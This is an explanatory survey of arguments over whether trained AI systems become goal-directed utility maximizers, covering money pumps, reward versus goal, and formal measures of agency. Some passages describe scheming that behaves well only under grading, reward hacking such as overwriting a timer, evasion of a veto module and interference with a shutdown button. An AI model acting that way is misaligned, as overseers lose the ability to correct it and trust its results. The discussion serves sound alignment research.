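John vetoes any change from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any change from anchovy to pepperoni. Both would rather have pepperoni than mushroom, but they can't get there by way of anchovy. Wentworth and Lorell suggest a contract in which each gives up a veto, with probabilities chosen so that anchovy is as common as before.

Suppose that over 100 evenings they have mushroom 60 times, with an offer to swap it for anchovy, and anchovy 40 times, with an offer to swap it for pepperoni. Without a contract, they refuse every offer. If they sign a contract under which David always gives up his veto and John gives up his with a probability of two-thirds, then on average 40 mushroom pizzas become anchovy and the 40 original anchovy pizzas become pepperoni, leaving 20 mushroom, 40 anchovy and 40 pepperoni. This raises John's expected total from 160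 to 200 and David's from 180 to 220.

An agent can use the same trick whenever it prefers one thing to another and has no preference between either of them and a third. By filling these gaps in its preferences at random, in the right proportions, it can swap some worse outcomes for better ones. If its preferences have no such pattern, they already fit a utility function. So Wentworth and Lorell conclude that only agents that maximize utility will have no further reason to change.

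Their argument depends on the veto rule. Thornley agrees that an agent that only trades for options it prefers will miss some gains, but an agent that can foresee getting pepperoni could accept anchovy as a step toward it, without a contract. An agent that can't foresee it won't know that it has missed anything, so it has no reason to change its preferences.

Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that it is odd to assume an agent that ignores the future when trading but plans for it when signing a contract. They suggest this could happen if a designer or training process sets a short-sighted agent's preferences in advance. This is probably the strongest version of their argument, and Thornley grants that training might make complete preferences hard to avoid. But this version doesn't show that a capable agent would see the need to complete its own preferences.

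Filling a gap in an agent's preferences also helps only if some series of offers are more likely than others. Suppose a short-sighted agent has no preference between A and B. In some series, choosing B leads to a better version of A later, so the agent loses out if it chooses A. In others, choosing A leads to a better version of B later, so it loses out if it chooses B. If both kinds are equally common, it loses out half the time whichever it chooses. If 60% are of the first kind, an agent designed to always choose B loses out 40% of the time, while one that picks at random loses out 50% of the time. An agent that could foresee the later offer would never lose out, even with incomplete preferences.

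### Petersen's proof

*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (Petersen, 2023) develops the idea behind Thornley's rule into a set of theorems. Under Petersen's rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality, an agent may choose any currently acceptable plan that wasn't worse than another such plan at an earlier point. He proves that an agent following this rule never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain, even under uncertainty.

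The result holds for several ways of planning. A naive agent picks the plan that looks best at each step and may change its mind later. For this agent, Petersen's proof under uncertainty assumes that the chance of an event doesn't depend on what the agent plans to do after it. A sophisticated agent predicts its own later choices and works backwards from them, and the proof for this agent doesn't need that assumption. A resolute agent sticks to its original plan, so it avoids the losses by construction.

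He also considers whether the rule would make the agent gradually behave as if its preferences were complete. Suppose the agent gives up the egg and a dollar for the album, and is then unexpectedly offered the egg alone. The rule makes it keep the album, though it doesn't prefer the album to the egg. To an observer, it seems to have a new preference.

Petersen argues that this isn't a problem when the agent knows which choices are coming. He compares the agent to a hungry and thirsty mule that can't rank a bale of hay against a bucket of water. Once the mule starts walking, we can tell which it will reach, but it had no preference when it set off. For agents that can be surprised, he proves limits on how far the gaps in their preferences close. If the surprises don't include new outcomes, the gaps don't close at all.

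New outcomes may close some gaps, but never all of them. Suppose an agent can compare outcomes only if they involve shutdown on the same day, and there are three possible days. Under Petersen's assumptions, which leave out chance events in this case, the agent will always have at least three options, one for each day, among which its choice is arbitrary.

Wentworth objected that the proposal just moved the problem to the start, because the agent picks a plan at the outset and then behaves as if it had complete preferences that fit the plan. If it happens to pick a plan in which nobody presses the shutdown button, it might stop people from pressing it. Petersen replied that what matters is whether the agent ever had a reason to prefer one result to the other. An agent with a gap in its preferences between them has no reason to use resources to make one more likely. This answers the objection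 if interfering with the button uses resources, because the agent can then compare the plan with one that gets the same result using fewer. But it doesn't exclude a plan in which interfering uses none.

### Costs and benefits of avoiding exploitation

In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, Bales (2023) suspects that the money pump for completeness does work when the aim is to predict behaviour, but he thinks the wider argument fails at three other points.

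Nobody has found a money pump for continuity. An agent that breaks this axiom might pay a penny to avoid a 10% risk of some terrible outcome, and also to avoid a 1% risk or a 0.001% risk. The agent gets a lower risk for its penny, so this isn't a guaranteed loss, though it looks extravagant. An AI that gave infinite weight to the suffering of infinitely many people might behave this way. It wouldn't be easy to cheat either. If a stranger promised it an infinite benefit for £100, it would have to consider whether there was a better use for the money, since the stranger might be lying. Bales notes that a modeller could drop continuity and use a less restrictive theory, or keep it as a simplifying assumption.

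He also doubts that advanced AI will avoid exploitation altogether. Successful institutions don't. Suppose Alice, Bob and Carol sit on a company's board and decide by majority vote:

| Member | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | Z | X | Y |
| Bob | X | Y | Z |
| Carol | Y | Z | X |

The board prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X, each by two votes to one. In theory, someone could exploit this cycle to take the board's money through repeated trades, but companies in highly competitive markets still use majority voting. Either the danger is small in practice or voting has benefits that make up for it. More intelligence might not prevent such cycles, because an agent that notices more differences between situations has more preferences to keep consistent.

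Immunity to money pumps is less beneficial than it seems, since an agent loses nothing to a pump that nobody operates. An exploiter has to know the agent's preferences, want to take advantage of them, and have the goods to trade. Events could also lead an agent into wasteful trades without anyone exploiting it, but Bales thinks this justifies protection only against losses that are likely to arise naturally. Immunity also doesn't stop someone from lying to the agent, threatening it, or using better knowledge of the stock market to profit at its expense.

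Making a system immune to exploitation also has drawbacks. Developers could put the same effort into making it better at something else, such as finance. The calculations can also be very demanding, since a system that describes the world with just 50 yes-or-no facts has about 10¹⁵ possible states to consider. It can use a coarser description or an approximation, but both have drawbacks.

Removing an inconsistency can also have a drawback when an AI designs its own successor. Suppose the AI prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and gives its successor the first two preferences but reverses the third, so that the successor prefers A to C. The successor will then pay to get A instead of C, which the original AI regards as paying for something worse. So the original AI has some reason to leave the inconsistency in place.

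Bales concludes that the drawbacks of full immunity to exploitation probably outweigh the benefits. He accepts a weaker claim, close to Grace's, that optimization will tend to push AI towards maximizing expected utility, especially in situations it often faces and where exploitation is a real danger.

The argument's final weakness is that its conclusion would tell us little about behaviour. As Shah's argument implies, even the agent that keeps paying to swap fruit until it is back where it started could be maximizing expected utility, if it likes apples at some times and quinces at others. To predict behaviour, we have to limit the possible utility functions, which requires knowledge about AI systems that the argument was meant to make unnecessary. Bales suggests, for example, that someone might argue that advanced AI will have goals with no limits of time or place, such as winning as many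 games of chess as possible. This would support the usual predictions that AI will try to survive and gain resources. But we might then learn more from knowing the system's goals than from knowing that it maximizes expected utility.

### What would show that the pressure is strong

The remaining disagreement is mostly about how strong the pressure is, and the theorems can't settle that. The AI Impacts conditions suggest that a strong case for Grace's argument would identify real losses caused by inconsistent preferences, show that systems or their developers notice and fix these losses, and show that the fixes make the systems better at pursuing the goals they already had. If developers only trained a system to refuse a few known bad trades, its other preferences might stay as inconsistent as before.

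By Bales's reasoning, the losses would also have to exceed the cost of preventing them. Losses in rare or artificial trades would not be enough evidence, since a system might be consistent in the situations it usually faces and inconsistent elsewhere. The defenders would have better evidence if company boards tended to abandon majority voting when competition became fierce enough. Wentworth and Lorell have a similar test for markets. If a market has incomplete preferences, someone should be able to make money by arranging contracts that complete them. Most economists think that no single utility function describes most real markets, which suggests either that the model leaves something out or that there is a lot of money to be made.

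Thornley's proposal depends on whether training closes gaps that developers tried to create, and his test with the egg and the dollar could help to find out. Researchers could give a trained system the same choice between two options many times, then improve one option slightly. If the system starts to choose the improved option every time, it was probably indifferent between the two. If it still sometimes picks the other, it has a gap. Researchers could repeat the test as training continued and the system became more capable. If the gaps kept closing despite developers' efforts to preserve them, the case for pressure towards completeness would be much stronger.

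Even if the gaps remained, Wentworth would want to know what the system does after it has started on a plan. Researchers would have to give it easy ways to influence its own shutdown partway through a task and check that it doesn't use them.

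## The reply from training: does selection for results produce goal pursuit?

Grace's argument about avoidable losses applies only to systems that already care about outcomes to some degree. Defenders of the third view have a second argument that tries to avoid this assumption. Developers reward results on long tasks, so training should produce systems that pursue results. If it does, those systems would care about outcomes, and it wouldn't matter that no theorem shows that agents must.

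### Rewarding results

The argument begins with Carlsmith's premise that people will have strong incentives to build agentic systems. A company with a faulty program would usually rather have it fixed than get advice about each step, and can check whether the program works more easily than it can judge every step. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards has a model attempt tasks whose results a program can check, such as writing code that must pass a set of tests. The training algorithm strengthens whatever in the network led to the successful attempts.

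Long tasks favour systems that recover from setbacks. Suppose each step of a task goes wrong 10% of the time. One system follows a fixed script and fails as soon as anything goes wrong. Another detects problems and fixes nine in ten of them, so it fails at only 1% of steps.

| Steps in the task | Fixed script succeeds | Self-correcting system succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 99% |
| 10 | 35% | 90% |
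| 100 | 0.003% | 37% |

The two systems earn almost the same reward on one-step tasks, but the script earns almost none on 100-step tasks. The self-correcting system also meets part of the definition of goal-directedness, since it tries another way when something blocks it.

Yudkowsky made a similar argument in a comment on Shah's essay years later. He wrote that strategies that run in circles will score worse in almost any training environment that grades later outcomes. He thinks this is also why animals mostly behave as if they had ranked desires. On this view, it doesn't matter that some strange preference over histories would justify running in circles, because the grader doesn't reward it.

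Another commenter thought it reasonable to expect developers to keep training systems on long tasks with graded outcomes, but noted that this is a forecast about developers rather than a theorem about agents.

The discussion then turned to a classroom stock-market game. Suppose the pupils don't care about ending up with money and only want prices to show their favourite numbers, such as 666. Their trades would leave obvious opportunities for profit, so theorems about coherent traders wouldn't describe them. Someone answered that these pupils would soon run out of money and players with coherent strategies would then dominate the trading.

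That answer is right about the game, but only because the pupils' preferences cost them money. Training likewise weakens a disposition only if it lowers the score on graded tasks, or if something that raises the score happens to displace it. The trading program that copies a profitable one but skips illegal trades would score lower if training graded it on profit and illegal trades were very profitable. If no graded task made an illegal trade profitable, its preference for legal trades would not lower its score.

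Training might also produce a network that does its own searching, which Evan Hubinger and colleagues named a mesa-optimizer in 2019. The training algorithm searches among possible networks for one that scores well, and a mesa-optimizer searches among possible plans for one that scores well on an objective of its own. Hubinger and colleagues expected varied tasks to favour such networks, since a network that can search doesn't need a stored answer for every situation. But a mesa-optimizer's objective may differ from the one it was trained on. For example, if every maze in training has a green exit, a network could learn to search for the shortest route to something green. It would score perfectly in training, but in a maze with a green plant and a red exit it would go to the plant.

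### What competence proves

Wentworth uses the term "selection theorem" for a result about the kind of agent that selection will favour across a broad class of environments. A standard result about betting is an example. Suppose several traders repeatedly bet on heads with a coin that lands heads 60% of the time, and each bet wins or loses the amount staked. A trader that maximizes its expected money stakes everything on every toss, so it has only about a 0.6% chance of having any money left after ten tosses. If a trader always stakes a fifth of its money, that money grows by about 2% a toss in the long run. After enough tosses, this trader will almost certainly be ahead of any trader that always stakes a different fraction.

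The successful trader behaves as if its utility were the logarithm of its wealth. But "stake a fifth" is a one-line rule, and a program that follows it doesn't need to represent wealth as a goal or plan to get more. If the coin's odds changed, the program would still stake a fifth. The theorem shows which behaviour will do well with this coin, but not what produces it.

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) derive what an agent must have learned if it performs well across many goals. Their agent receives a goal as an input, such as going to the kitchen and then turning on the dishwasher. A goal can have many steps and offer a choice between different sequences of steps. They assume that for every goal of up to n steps, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. They also assume that the environment has finitely many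 states and fixed rules, and that the agent can see which state it is in and can get from any state to any other. They make no assumption about how developers trained the agent or whether its preferences obey the axioms of rationality.

They prove that anyone could work out the environment's transition probabilities from such an agent's choices. Suppose that pushing a sticky door opens it 70% of the time, and a robot can close the door and try again. We give the robot a goal that it can achieve in either of two ways:

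- turn left, then push the door ten times and have it open at most r times
- turn right, then push the door ten times and have it open more than r times

A competent robot chooses the likelier way. The door has a 35% chance of opening at most six times and a 62% chance of opening at most seven times, so the robot turns right if r is 6 and left if r is 7. We can infer from this switch that the door opens about seven times in ten, without examining the robot's network or watching it push the door.

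For a transition with probability P, the estimate is off by at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For the sticky door, we can estimate the probability to within about 0.09 from an agent that achieves half the best possible success rate on goals of up to 101 steps. If the agent does as well on goals of up to 1,001 steps, the error falls to about 0.03. So even an agent that often fails must have an accurate model if it does this well on long enough goals, though the model may leave out rare events.

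The conclusion doesn't hold for an agent that considers only the next step. Such an agent needs to know that pushing is more likely to open the door than kicking, but not how likely either is. Richens and colleagues prove that nobody can recover the probabilities from its choices, even if those choices are optimal.

They also tested their method on agents trained in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about these agents. The method still recovered the environment's transition probabilities with a low average error, which fell as the agents learned to achieve longer goals.

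*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose partly at random and to agents that can't see the full state of the environment, if δ is below one half. The proof for the second kind of agent uses a strategy that makes one informed choice at the start and then moves at random. Cifuentes notes that the strategy works because the goals have no time limit, and that the result might fail if slow success counted for less. An agent can also achieve one of these goals without knowing it, because the goals concern the real state of the world, which the agent may not be able to see.

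*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) points out that "world model" covers many things, including learned simulators and video generators. Here it means an approximate table of transition probabilities. Richens and colleagues say they prove that the agent's policy encodes such a table, but not that the agent uses it to plan.

A world model also isn't a goal. The robot at the door tries for few or many openings depending on what we ask, and the theorem would still hold if the robot never did anything without a request. Because the theorem assumes that the system competently pursues whatever goals people give it, the theorem can't be evidence that training gives the system goals of its own.

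The theorem does matter for what would happen if training created such a goal. Richens and colleagues point out that an accurate model is enough, in principle, to find good policies for any well-defined objective without further experience. A system that had learned to carry out long tasks for its users would therefore already have much of the knowledge it needed to pursue a different goal.

### Reward and goal

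Even if training produces a goal, the goal may not be the reward. Turner argued this in 2022, against a view he had held during his doctorate on reinforcement learning theory. He was writing about algorithms that adjust a network directly according to the reward it receives, without learning a separate model to plan with.

Suppose a person trains a robot to tidy up by pressing a reward button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Just before each press, the network is mostly recognizing rubbish and steering the robot towards it, so the press strengthens those computations. Even if the robot later learns that the button changes its network, Turner sees no reason why it would want to press the button. A robot that cares about putting rubbish away can predict that pressing the button would train it to press buttons instead, and that less rubbish would reach the bin.

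Omohundro's chess robot protects its utility function by the same reasoning. Turner therefore assumes that training can produce a robot that competently pursues an outcome and defends its goal, and denies only that the outcome has to be reward. His argument is a stronger objection to the work of Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, whose agent tests whether its reward depends on the box or the camera because it is already trying to get reward.

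Training does select for high reward, but Turner replies that it selects equally for anything that always accompanies reward. If the robot gets a reward only for reaching a certain spot, and the only red object in the room is there, training favours reaching the spot and reaching the red object as much as it favours getting reward. He also points out that evolution selected for passing on genes, yet people don't generally try to pass on as many genes as possible.

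Yudkowsky and Soares use the same comparison with evolution to argue for a more alarming conclusion in their 2025 book. According to a critical essay, *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, the book's thesis is that AIs trained by something like today's methods will have preferences very different from human ones, and that once they are more powerful than people, they will kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing those preferences. The critics object that the book offers an extended metaphor in place of a testable theory.

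Evolution selected animals for reproductive success and produced animals that pursue other things, such as food and company. This supports the claims that selection for results can produce goals and that we can't infer those goals from what was selected for. But a single example can't show how often this happens, and evolution works differently from training. *Two notions of a goal* notes that people are born with very few goals in the sense of states they try to reach, and learn most of them from feedback during their lives.

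The same essay distinguishes this kind of goal, a target state that guides action, from a second kind, a success metric that a learning process uses to make changes. People keep learning all their lives, so both kinds are always at work in them. If developers stop training a system before they release it, the metric no longer changes the system, which then acts only on whatever targets it has acquired. Training can therefore push a system to act as if it had a particular goal, but what the system does after training depends on what produced that behaviour.

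Suppose the tidying robot always trained in a room with the bin in the north corner. At least four different dispositions would have earned it full reward:

| What guides the robot | If someone moves the bin | If it can reach the reward button |
|---|---|---|
| A habit of carrying rubbish to the north corner | Leaves rubbish in the empty corner | Ignores it |
| A goal of getting rubbish into the bin | Finds the bin | Avoids it |
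| A goal of getting reward | Finds the bin if that still earns reward | Presses it |
| Some other goal, which it can pursue once people release it | Finds the bin while people are watching | Avoids it while people are watching |

Developers can weaken the habit by moving the bin during training, and varied tasks favour goals over fixed routines in the same way. Variety doesn't separate the second disposition from the fourth, because a robot of the fourth kind does whatever the graders want as long as it expects them to be grading. Variety can also favour the third disposition. Turner observes that if a system trains on many tasks, each task strengthens its own skills, while all of them might strengthen computations about reward. But he adds that such training selects just as strongly for doing the rewarded tasks.

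Turner's claim about reward has drawn many objections. One critic wrote that it applies only to a narrow and largely obsolete class of systems, and that language models do optimize reward, since they exploit flaws in how developers grade them. Turner answered in *2025-era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target* that people use "reward hacking" for two things. One is finding an unintended way to pass a set of tests, such as hard-coding the answers. The other is pursuing the reward signal itself, and a system that did this would reliably choose reward over finishing the task if it could have only one. He thinks nearly all the known cases are of the first kind. A commenter on the follow-up mentioned an AI that was told to minimize a program's running time and overwrote the timer so that it returned zero, which looks more like the second.

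Turner has also withdrawn one of his arguments, which assumed that a system would learn to care about other things before it knew that reward existed. But a language model has already read about reward by the time reinforcement learning begins, so training could strengthen reasoning about reward from the start. He now considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022, when he made the argument, though he still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning won't produce it spontaneously.

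### Counting the goals that fit training

If several goals fit the training equally well, we need some way to judge which one the system is likely to have. Krakovna and Kramar assumed a random draw from the goals compatible with training. Other writers make a similar but looser argument. *Counting arguments in AI safety* describes the general form: if a space contains many more Xs than Ys, we should expect an X unless we have a strong reason to expect a Y. For example, if few of the goals an AI could have are compatible with human survival, we should expect it to have one that isn't.

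Carlsmith has discussed a counting argument about scheming, in which an AI pretends to share its developers' aims while planning to gain power for its own ends. A schemer could have almost any long-term goal, since many such goals would give it a reason to do well in training and get released. A non-schemer must have fairly harmless motives, which is a much narrower condition. So more possible schemers than non-schemers do well in training.

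Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reject this inference. They show that similar reasoning would predict that neural networks can't generalize. Suppose a network learns to sort photographs into cats and dogs from labelled examples, and we then give it ten new photographs. There are 1,024 ways to label the ten, and only one labels them all correctly. A network could fit the examples perfectly and still give any of these answers, so if we only counted the possibilities, we would expect it to do no better than a coin toss on new photographs. Trained networks usually do far better, because training favours some of the functions that fit the data over others.

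One commenter agreed that the strict version of the counting argument is very weak because it treats all goals as equally likely. Another defended the argument, noting that researchers had worked hard to find methods that avoid this kind of failure. Their success, this commenter argued, doesn't show that people were wrong to expect the failure beforehand, and nobody has yet found equivalent methods for scheming. The commenter added that, if Yudkowsky is right, people may get only one chance to solve the problem.

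This defence gives a reason for caution, but making it means conceding that the answer depends on the training method, which the count leaves out. Another difference between the two problems favours the worried side. Researchers can easily check whether a network generalizes to new photographs by holding some back, but a schemer might recognize a test and behave well, so good results would be weaker evidence that a model isn't scheming. Carlsmith welcomed the criticism and said he considers empirical work the most promising source of evidence about scheming, though he also thinks the theoretical arguments have had too little scrutiny.

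Both sides of this exchange count systems that have goals, so the count can't settle Ngo's doubt that training would reliably produce such a system.

### Rewarding more than outcomes

The argument from training also assumes that developers reward results alone. Barrington (2023), in *Absolutist AI*, proposes training systems with absolute constraints, which forbid certain acts however much good they would do. The proposed agent first compares its options by how seriously it expects each to violate its duties, and rounds these estimates so that tiny risks count as zero. It considers the value of the consequences only to break ties.

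Such an agent doesn't maximize expected value. In one of Barrington's examples, Ronnie is pointing a revolver at Amber, with one bullet in its 100 chambers. If the bullet is in the first chamber, pulling the trigger will kill her, but not pulling it will lead to many other deaths. If the bullet is anywhere else, pulling the trigger will only frighten her. Ronnie has a duty not to kill but no duty to save lives.

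- If he knew that the bullet was in the first chamber, he would not pull the trigger, because that would certainly kill her.
- If he knew that it was in another chamber, he would not pull the trigger, because frightening her would achieve nothing.
- If he doesn't know, the 1% risk of killing her rounds to zero, and he pulls the trigger to prevent the possible deaths.

An expected-utility maximizer that would refuse in the first two cases would also refuse in the third. Rounding would also allow an agent to take a 1% risk again and again, counting it as zero each time, until it had almost certainly killed someone. Barrington suggests that the rounding could become finer as the agent takes more risks.

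Barrington describes two ways to train an absolutist system. The first bases the reward on the risk the system takes as well as on the outcome. Suppose a painkiller cures headaches but has a 50% chance of killing the patient. An ordinary system learns to avoid prescribing it because the deaths bring large penalties, but it might take the same risk for a large enough benefit. The absolutist system gets a penalty every time it prescribes the painkiller, even when the patient recovers. The second trains two modules, one that proposes actions to maximize reward and another that vetoes any action with too great a risk of violating a duty.

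If this works, avoidable losses give the system no reason to abandon its duties, because breaking a duty to get a better outcome would have earned it less reward. Barrington concludes that arguments for pressure to abandon duties assume a reward that depends only on the value of outcomes. This is a good reply to the claim that training must produce agents that care only about results. But the gap between reward and goal affects this proposal too. A system penalized for risky acts might learn to avoid the risks, or it might learn to avoid only those its graders would notice.

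The two-module design has a similar weakness. Barrington expects the first module to learn which proposals the second will veto and to stop valuing them. But if a harmful plan gets past the second module and produces a good result, the first earns a reward for proposing it, so training encourages it to find the second module's mistakes. Barrington acknowledges that a system will have a motive to look for loopholes in its duties, and that designers would have to specify the duties precisely and instil them properly through training.

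Developers would also have to be willing to use these methods, which Barrington admits are technically harder. Shah's defenders and critics both recognize that the answer depends partly on competition. A developer who penalizes successful but risky behaviour may have a less profitable product than a rival who rewards results alone. The commenter who used the stock-market example listed competition, careless developers and the details of current training methods among the ways to argue that AI will care almost entirely about outcomes. The commenter added that each of these arguments has counter-arguments, and that the debate should mostly be about them.

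## Defining agency by a test instead of assuming it

Whether training produces goals depends partly on how we recognize them. A model that starts with a utility function can't tell us whether a system has goals, because it assumes one. Dennett's view suggests a test, which is that a system has goals to the extent that the intentional stance is useful for predicting what it does. He contrasted this stance with the physical stance, where we predict a thing's behavior from its physical makeup and the laws of physics, and the design stance, where we predict it from the thing's design. Since 2018, several groups of AI researchers have turned the idea into calculations and experiments.

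### Agents and devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compare two explanations of a system's behaviour. A "device" follows a rule that links its inputs to its outputs. An "agent" has a goal and usually picks the action that best serves it. Starting from even odds, they update on the behaviour with Bayes' rule:

P(agent | behaviour) = P(behaviour | agent) / (P(behaviour | agent) + P(behaviour | device))

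A falling stone is a device, because Newton's laws directly predict its parabolic path, while a desire to reach the ground leaves that path unexplained. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "heat when the room is below the set temperature" is about as simple as "keep the room near the set temperature". AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, includes a network that picks strong moves without looking ahead. A mechanical description of the network is a long list of apparently arbitrary numbers, while "it wants to win at Go" is short. So the intentional stance can suit a system that does no planning.

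The experiments use a triangle that moves around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The candidate devices choose each move based on their last move and the contents of the cell ahead, so there are more than 10¹⁴ possible rules. Each candidate agent has the goal of reaching one of the balloons.

| What the triangle does | Odds |
|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | Over 200 million to 1 for a device |
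| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | About 940 to 1 for an agent |
| Reaches the blue balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would do | Nearly 100,000 to 1 for an agent |
| Makes 100 random moves | About 12 to 1 for a device |

These odds depend on which agents the modeller includes. On another path, the triangle heads for the magenta balloon but turns away before reaching it and goes to the green one. If every candidate agent has one fixed goal, the odds are about a trillion to one that the triangle is a device. If the candidates can occasionally change goals, the odds are about 700 trillion to one that it is an agent. Similarly, a triangle that turns whenever it meets a wall is classified as a device, but the list of possible goals did not include "avoid walls".

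Orseau and colleagues also describe an ideal version that considers every computable rule and goal and gives more weight to shorter ones, much as AIXI does with its hypotheses. They argue that the bias from the starting weights soon fades as evidence accumulates. But one possible rule is a program that takes a goal, works out the best action and performs it. Adding this program turns any agent into a device whose description is longer by only a fixed amount, which limits how strongly the evidence can favour an agent. Penalizing rules that take a long time to compute weakens this limit, but it can make everything look like an agent, because the time an agent spends planning isn't penalized. Orseau and colleagues suggest compensating with a heavier penalty for complicated goals.

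This method can support a claim such as "a goal of gathering resources explains this system's record better than any simple rule does", but it can't show that the goal will explain the system's behavior in circumstances unlike those in the record.

### Changing what actions do

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents as, roughly, systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions affected the world differently. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent under this definition, because it would not grow if the pipe were wider.

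In their example, a mouse stands on the middle of three squares and chooses to go left or right. The floor is icy, so it slips the opposite way 25% of the time, and the cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. Going right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and going left with probability 0.3. An experimenter changes these conditions and lets the mouse learn about each change over repeated trials:

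- The cheese is now usually on the left. The mouse starts going left, so its choice depends on where the cheese is.
- The cheese is back on the right, but the mouse now slips 75% of the time. It again starts going left, so its choice depends on where its moves take it.
- The mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese. Changes in the ice now make no difference to its choice, so it cared about its position only as a means to the cheese.

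The same method could test for instrumental convergence. Suppose an office robot keeps away from a corridor that contains its off switch. If researchers disconnect the switch and the robot starts using the corridor once it has that information, then it was avoiding shutdown. If it also stops avoiding a working switch when its tasks no longer depend on its staying on, then it was avoiding shutdown only because of those tasks.

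Whether a system counts as an agent also depends on whether we include the process that created it. If someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room, an existing thermostat will carry on as before, so it is not an agent. But its designers would have built a different thermostat if they had known about the change, so the thermostat together with its design process is an agent. Kenton and colleagues make the same distinction in reinforcement learning, where the training process is an agent but the policy it produces generally isn't, because it stays fixed after training. A fixed policy that could read a notice about the rewired heater and act on it would presumably pass the test.

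Kenton and colleagues apply the method to a proposal for making content recommenders safer. Some researchers worry that a recommender might push users towards extreme views because such users' clicks are easier to predict. The proposal was to reward the system for the clicks predicted by a model of the user, instead of for actual clicks. Researchers had concluded in an earlier analysis that this removed any incentive to change users' opinions. Kenton and colleagues point out that developers commonly build such models from past clicks. If users' opinions responded differently to the recommendations, the predictions would change, and so would the system's policy. Under their definition, the system is therefore influencing its users' opinions in a goal-directed way.

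"Discovering Agents" proves that its procedure correctly identifies the agents and goals in a system, but the proof assumes that every agent maximizes expected utility, whatever the experimenter changes. It therefore doesn't cover a system that adapts clumsily, or only to some changes. The experimenter also has to choose the variables. If a model of a mouse looking for cheese leaves out the cheese, the procedure identifies the mouse's position as its goal. The procedure can also miscount agents, treating a person and a robot as one agent if they share a utility function.

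### Scoring how well a goal predicts

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, replace the yes-or-no answer with a score. They take a utility function and model how an agent with that utility function would behave at every level of competence, from the worst possible to the best. Each model is as random as it can be at its level. The score, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), measures how much better the most accurate of these models predicts the system's behaviour than random guessing does:

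MEG = max over m of E[log m(action) − log(1/k)], summed over the system's decisions

Here m is one of the models, k is the number of available actions, and E averages over what the system actually does. For a single decision, the models are those that give each option a probability proportional to exp(β × expected utility).

Suppose a mouse sees whether the cheese is on its left or its right, and goes towards it 80% of the time. Getting the cheese has utility 1 and missing it has utility −1. The model with β = ln 2 also goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, since 2 / (2 + 0.5) = 0.8. Its average log-probability is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50, compared with ln 0.5 = −0.69 for guessing, so the mouse scores 0.19.

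The formula gives very different results if the utility function can depend on everything the mouse sees and does:

| What the mouse does | Score for getting the cheese | Score for what it sees and does |
|---|---|---|
| Always goes towards the cheese | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Goes towards it 80% of the time | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Always goes away from it | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Always goes left | 0 | 0.69 |
| Moves at random | 0 | 0 |

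The mouse that always goes left is like Shah's agent that always picks the action starting with A. It gets the highest possible score if utility can depend on its own moves, and zero if utility depends only on the cheese. MacDermott and colleagues avoid the trivial result by leaving the system's actions out of the utility function. This doesn't refute Shah's construction, but it requires the modeller to specify what the system is supposed to be pursuing and then check whether it is. A mouse that always avoids the cheese scores as high as one that always finds it, because both are equally predictable from a utility function about cheese.

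The choice of variables can hide a goal as well as create one. A system that strongly pursues something nobody thought to measure may get a low score, so MacDermott and colleagues say that a lack of evidence for goal-directedness doesn't necessarily mean it is absent.

They also tried MEG on a small grid with a cliff, where wind sometimes blows the agent towards the edge. A policy that was optimal for reaching a single goal square scored 37.8 for the true reward. When there were three goal squares and reaching any of them was enough, the optimal policy scored only 16.8, since more policies do well at an easy task by chance. A search over many utility functions still gave it about 33.6, because it headed for the nearest squares, as it would if those were the only goals. A policy that acted at random 10% of the time scored 2.4 for the true reward and 26.1 in the wider search. The 2.4 is probably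 so low because MEG's models make mistakes less often when they lose more reward, while this policy was just as likely to slip beside the cliff as anywhere else.

MEG suits questions about degree, such as how strongly a recommender steers users' opinions, even if nobody knows which opinions it favours. It is worse at separating goals from means. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a system can affect next week only through what happens tomorrow, its score for tomorrow is at least as high as its score for next week. This lets researchers look for signs of long-term goals in short-term behaviour, but a high score for staying switched on tomorrow wouldn't show whether staying on is the system's goal or a means to another one. The score also covers only the situations the system encounters, so two almost identical policies can get very different scores if a different first move leads them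 into different situations.

### Policies that suit many rewards

Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, don't ask which goal a system has. They ask whether its policy looks like the product of some goal, and compare two ways of generating a policy. One picks a random action for each state. The other draws a random reward function and finds a policy that is optimal, or nearly so, for it. A policy's score is

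G(π) = P(π | random reward function) / P(π | random actions)

The cleaning robot has six policies, since it can wait, clean or switch off in the dusty room, and stay or switch off in the clean one. Suppose that cleaning always works, and that we draw a reward for each of the three states independently from the same distribution. Random actions produce each policy one time in six, which gives these scores:

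| In the dusty room | In the clean room | Share of reward functions for which it is optimal | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Stay | 1/3 | 2 |
| Switch off | Switch off | 1/3 | 2 |
| Wait | Stay | 1/6 | 1 |
| Wait | Switch off | 1/6 | 1 |
| Clean | Switch off | 0 | 0 |
| Switch off | Stay | 0 | 0 |

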